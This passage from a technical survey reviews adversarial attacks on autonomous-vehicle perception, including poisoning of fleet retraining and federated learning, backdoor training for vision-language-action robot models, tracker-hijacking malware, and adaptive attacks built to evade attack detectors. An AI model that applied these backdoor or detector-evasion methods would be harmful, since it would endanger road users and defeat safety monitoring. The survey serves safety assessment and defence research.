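*AdaptAV*, a research system from Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues (2026), automates the whole loop. The car uploads compressed video, and a large detector in the cloud, called the oracle, marks the objects in a sample of the frames. The system treats these marks as correct, uses them to retrain the small detector in the car, and sends the new weights back. In a test on recordings from an unfamiliar dataset, the small detector's average precision for cars rose from 0.6% to nearly 60%. Zhu and colleagues also built the loop into a prototype vehicle about two metres long.

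The system is meant to keep models accurate, but an evasion attack on the oracle can poison the car's small detector. The oracle is itself a neural network, and its average precision for people was only 45% in one test. If an altered image hides a pedestrian from the oracle, the pedestrian gets no label, and the small detector learns to treat that image as an empty road.

The way AdaptAV chooses frames could make this worse. One of its sampling methods keeps the frame with the most detected objects from each short period. Dede and colleagues altered a picture so that a traffic-sign detector reported more than 100 signs in it. If a picture had a similar effect on the oracle, this method would probably select it for training. Video compression might remove a faint perturbation before it reached the cloud, but it would do little against a bold pattern.

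How much corrupted data an attacker needs depends on the task. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that predicts doses of the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Corrupting 8% of its training data changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients. This is weak evidence about vision models, but it gives a sense of scale. Each round of retraining in the AdaptAV test used about 9,000 pictures, or half an hour of video at five frames a second. If all of it came from one car, 8% would be less than two and a half minutes of driving. In a dataset from a large fleet, one car's share would be tiny, so the attacker would need many cars or a scene that many cars pass.

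In the "SHOP" scenario, the attacker takes the second path without touching any digital data. The attacker puts up signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Cars stop for them and flag the event as unusual, and an employee corrects the model so that cars no longer stop for these signs. Once the update has reached the fleet, the attacker covers the "T" on real stop signs with an "H", and cars drive through.

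The employee's label is accurate, since a "SHOP" sign isn't a stop sign. The mistake is teaching the model to ignore it, when a cautious developer would treat anything so close to a stop sign as a damaged one. The last step also requires the attacker to alter each sign by hand, which takes about as much effort as removing it. A car that checks its map for stop signs might stop anyway. Dede and colleagues write that a robust review of the flagged events could easily detect the attack.

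### Federated learning

In federated learning, the vehicles keep their recordings and do part of the training themselves. Each one adjusts a copy of the model on its own data and sends the new weights to a server. In the basic method, the server averages the weights of all K vehicles, giving more influence to those with more data:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \theta_k$$

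Here θₖ are the weights from vehicle k, nₖ is its number of training examples, and n is the total. The arrangement protects privacy, but nobody at the server sees the pictures used to produce an update.

If a server takes a plain average of the weights that vehicles report, one dishonest vehicle can shift the shared model considerably. Suppose ten vehicles have equal amounts of data and nine report 0.50 for some weight. If the tenth reports 1.50, the average rises to 0.60, but the median stays at 0.50. Other robust methods discard updates that are unusually large or point in an unusual direction.

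A strict filter may also reject unusual updates from vehicles that haven't been compromised. A car that drives mostly in snow will produce different updates from one in a desert, and discarding them may deprive the model of exactly the experience it lacks. Puppala (2026), in *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices*, notes that secure aggregation can protect privacy by hiding individual updates from the server, but this also makes them difficult for the server to check. Puppala also describes robust aggregation as an open research problem, since attackers who know the defence have found ways around it.

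The evidence for vehicles is limited. Puppala simulated 240 add-on devices, such as diagnostic plugs, using invented sensor readings and no camera data. When a fifth of the participating devices were malicious, the resulting model still detected 84% of improper update requests. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes robust averaging to keep compromised cars from corrupting models that screen V2X messages, but reports no experiments. Neither work shows how well a compromised car could corrupt a shared vision model.

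### Backdoors and borrowed weights

A backdoor needs a more deliberate form of training. If τ is the trigger, such as a small coloured square, and t is the output that the attacker wants, the weights θ can come from

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i L(F_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i L(F_\theta(x_i + \tau), t)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers on normal pictures, and the second rewards the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

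An evasion attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, but an attacker who tampers with training or updates can choose a trigger in advance and change the weights so that the model responds to it. The trigger can therefore be simple and work in many scenes, and the attacker doesn't have to compute anything while the car is moving. It can also be physical, like the mark on a stop sign in Biggio and Roli's example, so the attacker doesn't need access to the video.

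An ordinary test uses only clean pictures, so a backdoored model can pass it with a normal score. A robustness test that searches for small perturbations may also miss the backdoor, because a visible sticker used as the trigger usually changes the picture far more than the test allows.

This is easier to arrange with robot policies, since many developers start from the same public weights. *BadVLA* (2025) describes itself as the first backdoor framework for vision-language-action models. It argues that older methods don't work well on these models, because a robot acts over many steps and because the picture, the instruction and the action are so intertwined in the model that corrupting one input doesn't give direct control over what the robot does.

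*BadVLA* trains the model in two phases. The attacker first trains the perception module, which turns pictures into features, so that pictures with the trigger produce features slightly but reliably different from those of clean pictures. The attacker then freezes that module and trains the part that chooses actions, using only clean data, which restores normal performance on ordinary tasks. The action part is never trained on the features that the trigger produces, which is presumably why its behaviour goes wrong when they appear.

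The patches of Xu and colleagues also disturb an image's features, but the researchers had to find a patch that worked on an unmodified encoder. An attacker using *BadVLA* builds the weakness into the encoder and can then choose the trigger freely.

The attack's second phase uses clean data, which is worrying for anyone who reuses pretrained weights. A developer who downloads a vision encoder, freezes it and trains a new action module on trustworthy recordings follows much the same procedure. If the encoder already separates triggered images from clean ones, careful checks of the developer's own data would not reveal it. Retraining the encoder as well might weaken this separation, but this is not guaranteed.

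## From a wrong prediction to an unsafe movement

A camera frame lasts a thirtieth of a second, so one misread frame cannot move a car far. An error becomes dangerous only if the stages after the vision network fail to correct or override it. These can include a tracker that follows objects across several frames, other sensors, a planner that keeps a safety margin, an emergency brake and a human driver.

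### How long an error has to last

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how a typical tracker works. The tracker predicts where each known object should appear in the next frame and matches the detector's new boxes to these predictions by their overlap. Two settings, H and R, protect it against detection errors. It accepts a new object only after H frames of steady detection, and it drops a known object only after R frames without a match. During those R frames, it assumes the object is still moving as before.

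Take a camera running at 30 frames a second and a tracker that drops an object after 10 missed frames. An attacker needs a third of a second of unbroken error before the planner loses the object, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 4.6 metres in that time. When the attack ends, the tracker needs another H frames to accept the object again. An attack that hides an object for n frames in a row, with n greater than R, therefore hides it from the planner for about

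$$t = \frac{n - R + H}{\text{frames per second}}$$

With R = 10 and H = 6, an attack on 30 frames hides the object for 0.87 seconds, and an attack on 60 frames hides it for 1.87 seconds.

Whether the car then crashes depends on its braking distance, v²/2a for a speed v and a deceleration a. At 50 km/h, it needs 28 metres to stop with gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) and 16 metres with hard braking (6 m/s²). If the planner loses track of a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead before the car has begun to brake, 28 metres remain after the shorter attack, and the car can still stop almost comfortably. Only 14 metres remain after the longer attack, so the car hits the vehicle at about 18 km/h despite braking hard.

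An emergency brake with its own radar could act earlier, because it doesn't depend on the camera's tracker. A driver may be too slow, since the car covers 35 metres during the 2.5-second reaction time that Zhou and colleagues assumed in their openpilot simulations.

A high success rate per frame doesn't guarantee a long enough run of errors. If an attack works on each frame with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, it works on ten frames in a row only 3% of the time. At 90% per frame, the figure is 35%. Jia and colleagues cite a recommended setting that keeps a lost object for two seconds, or 60 frames, and conclude that erasing an object would take a success rate of more than 98%. But neighbouring frames look alike, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next, which makes long runs of errors more likely than these calculations suggest.

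### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how published attacks on stop signs affect a whole driving system. The attacks were physical, with patches printed on full-size signs. The team filmed the signs from the driver's side of the road, from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner from the driving system Baidu Apollo and speed control from openpilot, and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections at the miss rate measured for each distance.

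None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although their success rates against the detectors averaged about 45%. The highest rate was 71.2%, against the detector YOLO v2. That figure is the plain average of nine distance ranges, and the individual results show how little it means:

| Distance to the sign | Ordinary sign missed | Attacked sign missed |
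|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% |

YOLO v2 can't detect any stop sign beyond 20 metres, so most of the attack's apparent success comes from distances where the detector would have missed an ordinary sign too. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The patch had a clear effect only in the last 10 metres, where a car at these speeds couldn't stop in time even if it detected the sign.

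The other detectors could detect the sign from farther away, and Wang and colleagues attribute the failed attacks on them to the tracker. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker already had the sign in memory when the car had to brake.

The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 metres to stop with hard braking and about 36 metres with gentle braking. An attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in 96.1% of frames at 30 to 35 metres but in only 0.3% at 15 to 20 metres. With gentle braking, this attack made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with the settings from Autoware, another open driving system. With hard braking, the car always stopped. YOLO v5 also missed about half of the ordinary signs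 at 30 to 35 metres, so the attack may not explain all the failures.

### Designing an attack for the whole car

The team then built these facts into the attacks with a method called SysAdv. Earlier attackers had trained patches on every apparent size of sign equally often. But as a car approaches at constant speed, the sign grows slowly at first and quickly at the end. If s is its size in pixels, the number of frames at that size is proportional to 1/s². The sign doubles between 40 and 20 metres and again between 20 and 10, but the first doubling takes twice as long. SysAdv trains on sizes in these proportions and ignores distances at which the car can't yet detect the sign or can no longer stop.

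Together, the two changes raised the average violation rate from zero to about 70%, while either one alone raised it to between 20% and 28%. The improved attack on YOLO v5 made the car run the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph but in only one of ten at 25 mph, even with an extra adjustment. A slower car can brake later, so the patch has to keep working at close range, where it was weakest.

Unlike the stop-sign attacks, an existing attack that put a patterned T-shirt on a pedestrian did cause collisions, in an average of 47% of simulated runs before the team improved it and 82% afterwards. The finding of no stop-sign violations also comes from only ten runs per setting. Even if the true violation rate were 20%, all ten runs would be safe about one time in nine. The simulation also deleted each detection independently, which made long sequences of missed detections rarer than they may be on a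 road.

A digital attacker avoids some of these limits by adapting the perturbation to every frame, but which frames matter still depends on the tracker's memory and the braking distance.

### Misleading the tracker

Erasing an object defeats a tracker slowly, because the tracker keeps the object's track for a time after detections stop. Jia and colleagues instead erase the real bounding box and create a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker then estimates that the object is moving sideways, as happens with PosePert's false V2X data. When the attack stops, the false track continues in that direction, and the real object may no longer be close enough to match it.

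In tests on 20 clips from a public driving dataset, the attack usually needed to alter only two or three frames. With three, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only erased the bounding box succeeded at most 25% of the time. The clips were recordings, so no car reacted to the error. With the recommended settings, the tracker can keep a false object for two seconds but loses a real one for only about 0.2 seconds. A false alarm therefore looks easier to cause than a crash.

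Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, turned this idea into RoboTack, an attack on the live camera feed that includes a method for selecting when to start. They assume the attacker knows the driving software and can alter the video but can't send commands to the steering or brakes.

RoboTack exploits the Kalman filter, the part of the tracker that combines its prediction p with the newly measured position z:

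$$\hat{x} = p + K(z - p)$$

K lies between 0 and 1. If K is 0.5 and every false box lies 10 centimetres to the left of the prediction, the estimate moves 5 centimetres further left with each frame, or a metre in 20 frames. The filter is designed for random errors, and random errors of the same size would mostly cancel. RoboTack keeps each shift within the detector's normal range of error, so no single frame looks suspicious.

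RoboTack times its attack using the car's safety margin, which is the distance the car can travel before hitting something minus the distance it needs to stop. A small neural network predicts how small that margin would become if the attack lasted k frames. RoboTack attacks only if the predicted margin is small enough, and it uses the fewest frames needed to make it that small.

Jha and colleagues tested it on Baidu Apollo in a simulator, with two cameras running at 15 frames a second and a lidar. The table compares RoboTack with the same attack at random times:

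| What the car misjudges | Frames altered (median) | Accidents, random timing | Accidents, chosen timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian disappears | 14 | 10.4% | 82.6% |
| Pedestrian seems to move aside | 32 | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| Car ahead disappears | 48 | 4.4% | 31.7% |
| Car ahead seems to move aside | 65 | 2.8% | 17.3% |

Overall, 52.6% of the runs ended in an accident when the attack's timing was chosen, compared with 5.1% when it was random. Apollo tried to brake hard in every run that ended in an accident, but too late. The attack on the pedestrian lasted about 0.9 seconds, less than most drivers would need to notice and react. The attacks on cars lasted longer, at three to four seconds.

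The team counted a run as an accident if the safety margin fell below 4 metres, because the simulator stops when objects come closer than that. Some of these cars might have stopped in time. The team also carried out the attack using fault injection, which inserts errors into running software, so the experiment is better evidence of how a shifted box affects a car than of how reliably faint pixel changes can shift one.

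### What a second sensor can check

The difference between cars and pedestrians in RoboTack's results comes from sensor fusion. Apollo's lidar detected cars from far away, so its data could contradict false camera output, but it detected pedestrians only at shorter distances. When only the camera detected a pedestrian, Apollo delayed registering the pedestrian even without an attack. A second sensor therefore protects a car only where that sensor works well, and requiring both sensors to detect an object can delay the response to real objects.

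Some errors also lie outside what the second sensor can measure. Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested two small robot cars at an intersection. One carried a screen showing an adversarial patch, which made the other car's detector read a pedestrian sign as a stop sign. The deceived car stopped and let the first one go ahead. The attack maximised

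$$p_{\text{stop}} \times p_{\text{object}} \times \mathrm{IoU}$$

where the first two terms are the detector's confidence in the label "stop sign" and in the presence of an object. The IoU, or overlap with the real sign's box, keeps the false stop sign where the lidar finds a real object. The lidar can confirm that a sign stands there, but it can't read it. This was a physical attack, but a digital attacker could use the same loss.

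### Driving models that reason

Models that plan directly from images don't need a separate tracker to determine the planner's input. *ReasonBreak* tested two of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, which generate a short explanation before generating a path. The attack changes capitalization, scrambles words and adds typos in the written instruction, but does not change the images. In the closed-loop test, it applied one random corruption at each step, without searching for the most harmful one.

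Across 50 simulated clips, the attack succeeded in 72% of cases for Alpamayo1 and 48% for Alpamayo1.5, where success meant that the car strayed further from the recorded path over several steps than it did without the attack. Collisions rose by only three or four for Alpamayo1, an increase small enough to be partly chance. When the cars entered the wrong lane or left the road, they did so an average of 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier than without the attack.

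Some runs went better under attack than without it, because Alpamayo1.5 often left the road on its own and a disturbance sometimes steered it away from that mistake. *ReasonBreak* rightly doesn't count this as robustness, since almost any change of direction may help a car that is already leaving the road. Chance can also make a run worse, so a crash during an attack doesn't prove that the attack caused it. A fair test needs repeated runs without an attack, and preferably runs with random disturbances of the same size.

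The written explanations were a poor guide to safety. The reasoning often changed a lot while the path stayed almost the same, and sometimes the path changed a lot with little change in the reasoning. In a separate test on recorded scenes, the predicted collision rate fell slightly, from 8.3% to 6.9%, when attacks changed Alpamayo1's stated plan. An engineer who monitored only the explanations would miss some dangerous errors and raise alarms about harmless ones.

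### Which failure chains researchers have tested

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for studies that followed an attack all the way to the vehicle's behaviour. From 9,748 search results and the references of the best candidates, they kept 21. The table shows some of the chains, from the attacker's change to the movement:

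| What the attacker changes | Wrong prediction | Movement | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image, to create many false boxes | Overloaded tracker loses an object | Crash into another car | Simulator |
| Camera image, to shift a box (RoboTack) | Car or pedestrian seems to move | Hard braking or a crash | Simulator |
| Camera image or network weights | Wrong steering angle, missed traffic light | Car leaves the road or ignores the light | Simulator |
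| Roadside billboard | Wrong steering angle | Car leaves the road | Simulator |
| Light entering the camera, with a laser | Wrong traffic-light colour | Car runs a red light or stops | Simulator |
| Road surface, with painted dots | False lane marking | Car follows it towards oncoming traffic | Tesla |
| Road or wall, with a projector | False sign or person | Braking or a wrong turn | Tesla and Renault |

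In the first chain, an attack called SlowTrack gives the tracker so many false boxes that the software becomes too slow to follow the real ones. The attack doesn't need to create any particular false object, and it caused crashes in 95% of simulated tests.

Only two of the 21 studies used full-size cars, and both changed the scene outside the car. There is even less evidence about digital attacks. The taxonomy lists six studies in which the attacker changes the network's input while the vehicle is running. One, by Wang and colleagues, used printed patches, and another altered lidar data that vehicles share. The other four altered camera images and relied mainly on simulation. The list omits the Lexus experiment of Zhou and colleagues. It also omits the closed-loop tests of Adversarial Flow Matching and of false V2X data, which came after the search ended in January 2024.

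No study in the taxonomy attacks the modules that estimate the vehicle's position or control its movements, and only one attacks a planning module. Systems that combine several kinds of sensor were attacked about as often as those with one kind. However, nearly all the attacks on combined systems required full knowledge of the network, so combining sensors may still make attacks harder.

The taxonomy can't show how often attacks affect the vehicle's movement, because Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues left out studies that reported no failure of the whole system. For example, they excluded AD², an attack on drones that track objects by camera. They also found little research on why some attacks fail to spread beyond the network. Failed attacks would be at least as useful to a safety engineer as successful ones, because they show which stage stopped the error.

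### Using the evidence in a safety assessment

An attack's average success rate against a detector is a poor measure of crash risk. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an attack with a component success rate of 71.2% never made the car run a stop sign, while another with 62.3% did so in every trial at 35 mph. The two attacks had different targets, but the main difference was that the second hid the sign before the car had to brake.

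An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous, since an attacker who chooses when to attack may need only a few frames. Component tests are more useful when they report how errors vary with distance and how long each unbroken run of errors lasts, because an engineer can compare those figures with a particular car's tracker settings and braking distance. These tests can also show whether a new version of a detector is weaker than the old one under the same attack, but not whether the emergency brake would prevent a crash, especially if it uses the same camera.

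Simulators let researchers crash a car thousands of times and change one setting at a time. RoboTack compared chosen and random timing over 1,702 runs, which nobody could repeat with real cars and pedestrians. But the results depend on the simulator's images, sensors and rules, as the 4-metre limit shows.

Tests on small robots include real lenses, lighting and processing delays, but the robots' low speed makes them a poor model of a car's safety margin, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that brakes at 3 m/s² stops within 40 centimetres, while a car at 50 km/h needs 16 metres with hard braking. During an error lasting a third of a second, the robot travels half a metre and the car 4.6 metres, so the robot can often recover from a mistake that would leave the car no room to stop. A small robot that stops at a false sign shows that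 the deception works with a real camera, but it doesn't show what a car in traffic would do.

Tests with full-size cars provide the most direct evidence but usually have the fewest trials, as with the Lexus that hit a dummy car. Wang and colleagues measured detection on a real road and simulated the rest of the drive. A developer could do the same for a digital attack by running altered recordings through the production detector and feeding its errors into a simulator with the car's own tracker and brakes. Keeping the errors in their original order would preserve the long runs that random deletion breaks up.

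## How hidden the perturbations are, and what detects or blunts them

Papers on adversarial attacks usually call a perturbation hidden if people can't see it. Since nobody watches the frames that enter a driverless car's network, a perturbation there mainly has to evade automatic monitors. An attacker may also want it to go unnoticed if someone later reviews the car's recordings, and want the car's behaviour to look like an ordinary fault.

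An attack can be hidden in one respect and obvious in another. A faint perturbation attracts attention at once if it makes the car swerve, while the slight steering error caused by heavy noise may pass for poor calibration. *AdvGLOW* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes its altered traffic pictures as hard for both people and algorithms to detect, but those two claims need separate tests.

The evidence an attack leaves depends on whether the car saves its frames before or after malicious code alters them. If it saves them before, the recording looks normal and an accident looks like the network's own mistake. An engineer could still expose the attack by running the network on the saved frames and comparing the result with what the car did. If the car saves the altered frames, forensic software can search them for signs of editing. However, when Hasan and colleagues erased vehicles and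 pedestrians from roadside video, existing forensic models did not reliably detect the edits.

### What pixel norms miss

Pixel norms ignore where a change falls and what pattern it forms. The structural similarity index, SSIM, takes both into account by comparing the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

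Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance and σ_xy the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Identical patches score 1. The following changes all move every pixel by exactly 8/255, so they have the same L2 and L∞ norms:

| Change to a grey patch | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Brighten a smooth patch evenly | 0.998 |
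| Add random ups and downs to a strongly textured patch | 0.99 |
| Add random ups and downs to a smooth patch | 0.48 |

This matches experience, since noise is much easier to see in a clear sky than in foliage.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) instead passes both pictures through a trained network and measures how far apart their features are, so lower scores mean smaller differences. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 and SSIM of 0.892 for perturbations of 8/255. Saving a picture as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. By LPIPS, the perturbations therefore changed the pictures about as much as the crop did, though some of the altered pictures looked different on close inspection.

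Perturbations with larger budgets are much more visible. In *RAID* (2025), a set of altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised LPIPS from 0.09 to 0.24 and lowered SSIM from 0.85 to 0.63. *RAID* doesn't call any of its perturbations imperceptible, because people may still see a change that either measure rates as small.

Studies with human viewers differ on how reliable these measures are. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how visible different attacks were to people, and did better than the L2 norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that no pixel norm matched people's judgements of small changes, and neither did SSIM or a distance based on network features. Both results may be right, because a measure can rank attacks correctly on average and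 still misjudge individual images.

Even a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see in a very small picture. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool a robust network. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of pictures altered this way no longer match their original label.

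### Flicker and rare attacks

In video, changes between frames can reveal an attack. If the attacker computes each frame's perturbation separately, the noise differs from one frame to the next, and a viewer may notice flicker even though each frame looks normal by itself. *FeatureFool* (2025), an attack on networks that classify video clips, measures this with a temporal inconsistency index. The index estimates how the scene moved, shifts one frame to match the next, and averages the remaining differences:

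$$\sum_k c_k\,(x_k - \omega_k)^2$$

Here x_k is a pixel in one frame, ω_k is the matching pixel from the shifted frame, and c_k excludes places where the motion estimate is unreliable. Against one network, raising the attack's strength setting from 0.1 to 1 increased its success rate from 29% to 95%, but also raised the index from 2.0 to 10.6 and lowered SSIM from 0.92 to 0.39.

An attacker can reduce flicker by moving the perturbation along with an object, as Zhou and colleagues did with the car ahead. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) makes consistency between frames part of the attack's goal. A universal perturbation stays in place while the scene moves, like dirt on the lens, so it doesn't flicker, but comparing frames could still detect it.

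Altering fewer frames also leaves less evidence. *ANNIE* (2025) attacks robots by altering frames at fixed intervals, such as every third frame, or by choosing frames as the task develops and skipping more of them as a movement nears completion. The second method, which is irregular, is meant to be harder to trace. Altering only a few frames suits attacks on driving because dangerous moments are rare. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) gives the example of an intersection, where the best time to attack is often while the car is crossing. But the tracker may filter out an error that lasts only a frame or two.

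### What a detector can look for

Where the camera link is authenticated, other detectors are needed only for changes made after the computer has checked the data.

Some detectors examine image statistics. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and a perturbation may add fine variation that disturbs this pattern. Rain, darkness and cheap sensors also disturb it, so the detector has to distinguish an attack from a poor-quality image.

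Others check whether two networks agree. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with a segmentation network that outlines each object. If the two find N₁ and N₂ objects, and m of these match in position and label, the agreement score is

$$C = \frac{2m}{N_1 + N_2}$$

If one network detects ten objects, the other detects eight, and six of them match, the score is 0.67. The system raises an alarm if the score falls below a chosen threshold.

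One study tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 driving pictures, using 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255. It measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. Every pair exceeded 85%, and the best reached 99.9%. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar designs. The perturbation fooled both networks, but it made them detect different nonexistent objects in different places. Detection was less accurate with smaller budgets, but those attacks also did less damage.

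Comparing frames works best against sudden errors. The PRBI method of Yu and colleagues, for example, checks shared V2X detections against the previous frame. But a rule that requires several frames to agree will accept an error that persists. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found that patches caused runs of errors averaging 6.2 to 7.8 frames, long enough to satisfy a rule that requires three to five frames to agree.

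A car can also compare its camera images with lidar data, or with the motion that its wheel and inertial sensors measure. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which studies attacks that delay sensor data, recommends checking for repeated frames, irregular timing and disagreement between sensors. It also tested a detector trained to recognize matching camera and lidar data, and found that irregular delays exposed fundamental limits in this approach.

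Processing time can reveal an attack that runs on the car's own computer. In Nguyen and colleagues' robot experiments, PGD slowed processing drastically and often made the steering oscillate rapidly. A stored universal perturbation or a small generator slows processing much less, and an attack run on separate hardware may not slow it at all.

### AD²: three attacks and a detector

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, measured how camera attacks affect a simulated car's driving and how well a small network detects them. Their detector has the same name as an unrelated attack on drones. They tested two driving models, TransFuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop runs on one 1,130-metre route in CARLA with dense traffic. The attacker altered only the camera pictures and could not query either model:

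- **Poltergeist** blurs the picture, imitating the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser.
- **SNAL** (Steal Now, Attack Later) adds ghost objects from data collected in advance, with an L∞ budget of 4 or 8 out of 255.
- **ESIA** adds coloured strips, imitating electromagnetic interference with the camera's circuits.

Only SNAL is designed as a digital attack. The other two represent attacks on the camera hardware, which the simulation imitates by editing pictures.

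The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but does both once scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. Without an attack, TransFuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74. The simulation ran at 20 frames a second, so altering every eleventh frame means about two altered frames a second:

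| Attack | TransFuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, 4/255 | 23 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Ghost objects, 8/255 | 5.4 | 22 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Strips, low | 13 | 13 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Strips, medium | 70 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Strips, high | 0.3 | 100 | 22 | 60 | 13 | 100 |

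The paper's headline loss of up to 99% comes from constant attacks such as blur, which is easy to see. Constant blur was also the only attack that pushed both cars far from the centre of their lane, by an average of 1.5 metres for TransFuser and 5.1 metres for Interfuser.

The other results are erratic. Sahu and colleagues write that SNAL grew stronger with a larger budget, but when it altered every fourth frame, TransFuser scored 1.1 with the smaller budget and 22 with the larger one. Interfuser scored 100 under three of the attacks, higher than in the normal run, where its cautious safety controller made it run out of time. The scores appear to come from one run per setting, so a single collision can change a result by 40 points. It is plausible that altering two frames a second can destabilise a car, but confirming this would take repeated runs on more routes.

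The detector takes pictures from three cameras at two successive moments. A small convolutional network reduces each picture to 64 numbers. One transformer then compares the three overlapping views, and another compares the two moments. The output is one of four labels: normal, Poltergeist, SNAL or ESIA. Sahu and colleagues trained it on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another:

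| Detector | Accuracy | SNAL pictures correctly labelled | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two statistical outlier tests | 40% | 0% | – |
| Sharpness measure | 58.5% | 0% | – |
| CyberDet, a larger network | 98.1% | 99.3% | 0.26 ms |
| AD² | 100% | 100% | 0.16 ms |

The statistical methods recognised blur every time but never SNAL, whose images were statistically almost the same as normal ones. The two trained networks still found a pattern in the SNAL images, so a network trained to recognise perturbations of 4 or 8 out of 255 may detect them.

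The delay is tiny compared with the 50 milliseconds between frames, at least on the desktop graphics card used in the test. False alarms may be the harder problem. AD² raised none on 1,780 normal examples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that rate would mean about 120 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine several results before reacting.

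Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm from the detector could trigger a safe stop, but they didn't connect the detector to the car. The thief in Peri and Wool's scenario could exploit such a response by deliberately setting off the detector to stop the car.

### Attackers who know the detector

AD² trained and tested on the same three attacks, so its perfect score says nothing about a fourth, or about an attacker who tries to avoid detection. If D(x) is a detector's suspicion score, an attacker who knows the detector can maximise

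$$L(F(x+\delta), y) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

within the usual budget. The first term causes the error, the second keeps the detector quiet, and λ balances them. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to bypass ten detectors in a 2017 paper that Sahu and colleagues cite.

Sahu and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce. This argument is reasonable for Poltergeist and ESIA, but it doesn't apply to SNAL, because an attacker who can write directly to the images controls every pixel.

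Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested an adaptive attack that increased both networks' losses while making their outputs resemble each other. The average agreement score was 0.91 on clean images, 0.10 under an ordinary attack on the detector, and 0.52 under the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack still lowered average precision, on a scale up to 100, from 29.8 to 1.2 for one network and from 19.8 to 2.7 for the other.

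The AUC under this attack was still 95%. This isn't directly comparable with the 99.9% figure, because the precision figures show that the adaptive test used a pair with different designs, not the best pair. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit acknowledge that the attack's loss could be improved, so a better attack might be more effective.

Breaking defences may also be getting easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could break published defences without human help. One system broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so these rates are probably out of date.

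### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to make the network itself harder to fool. It looks for weights θ that work well even on the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(F_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

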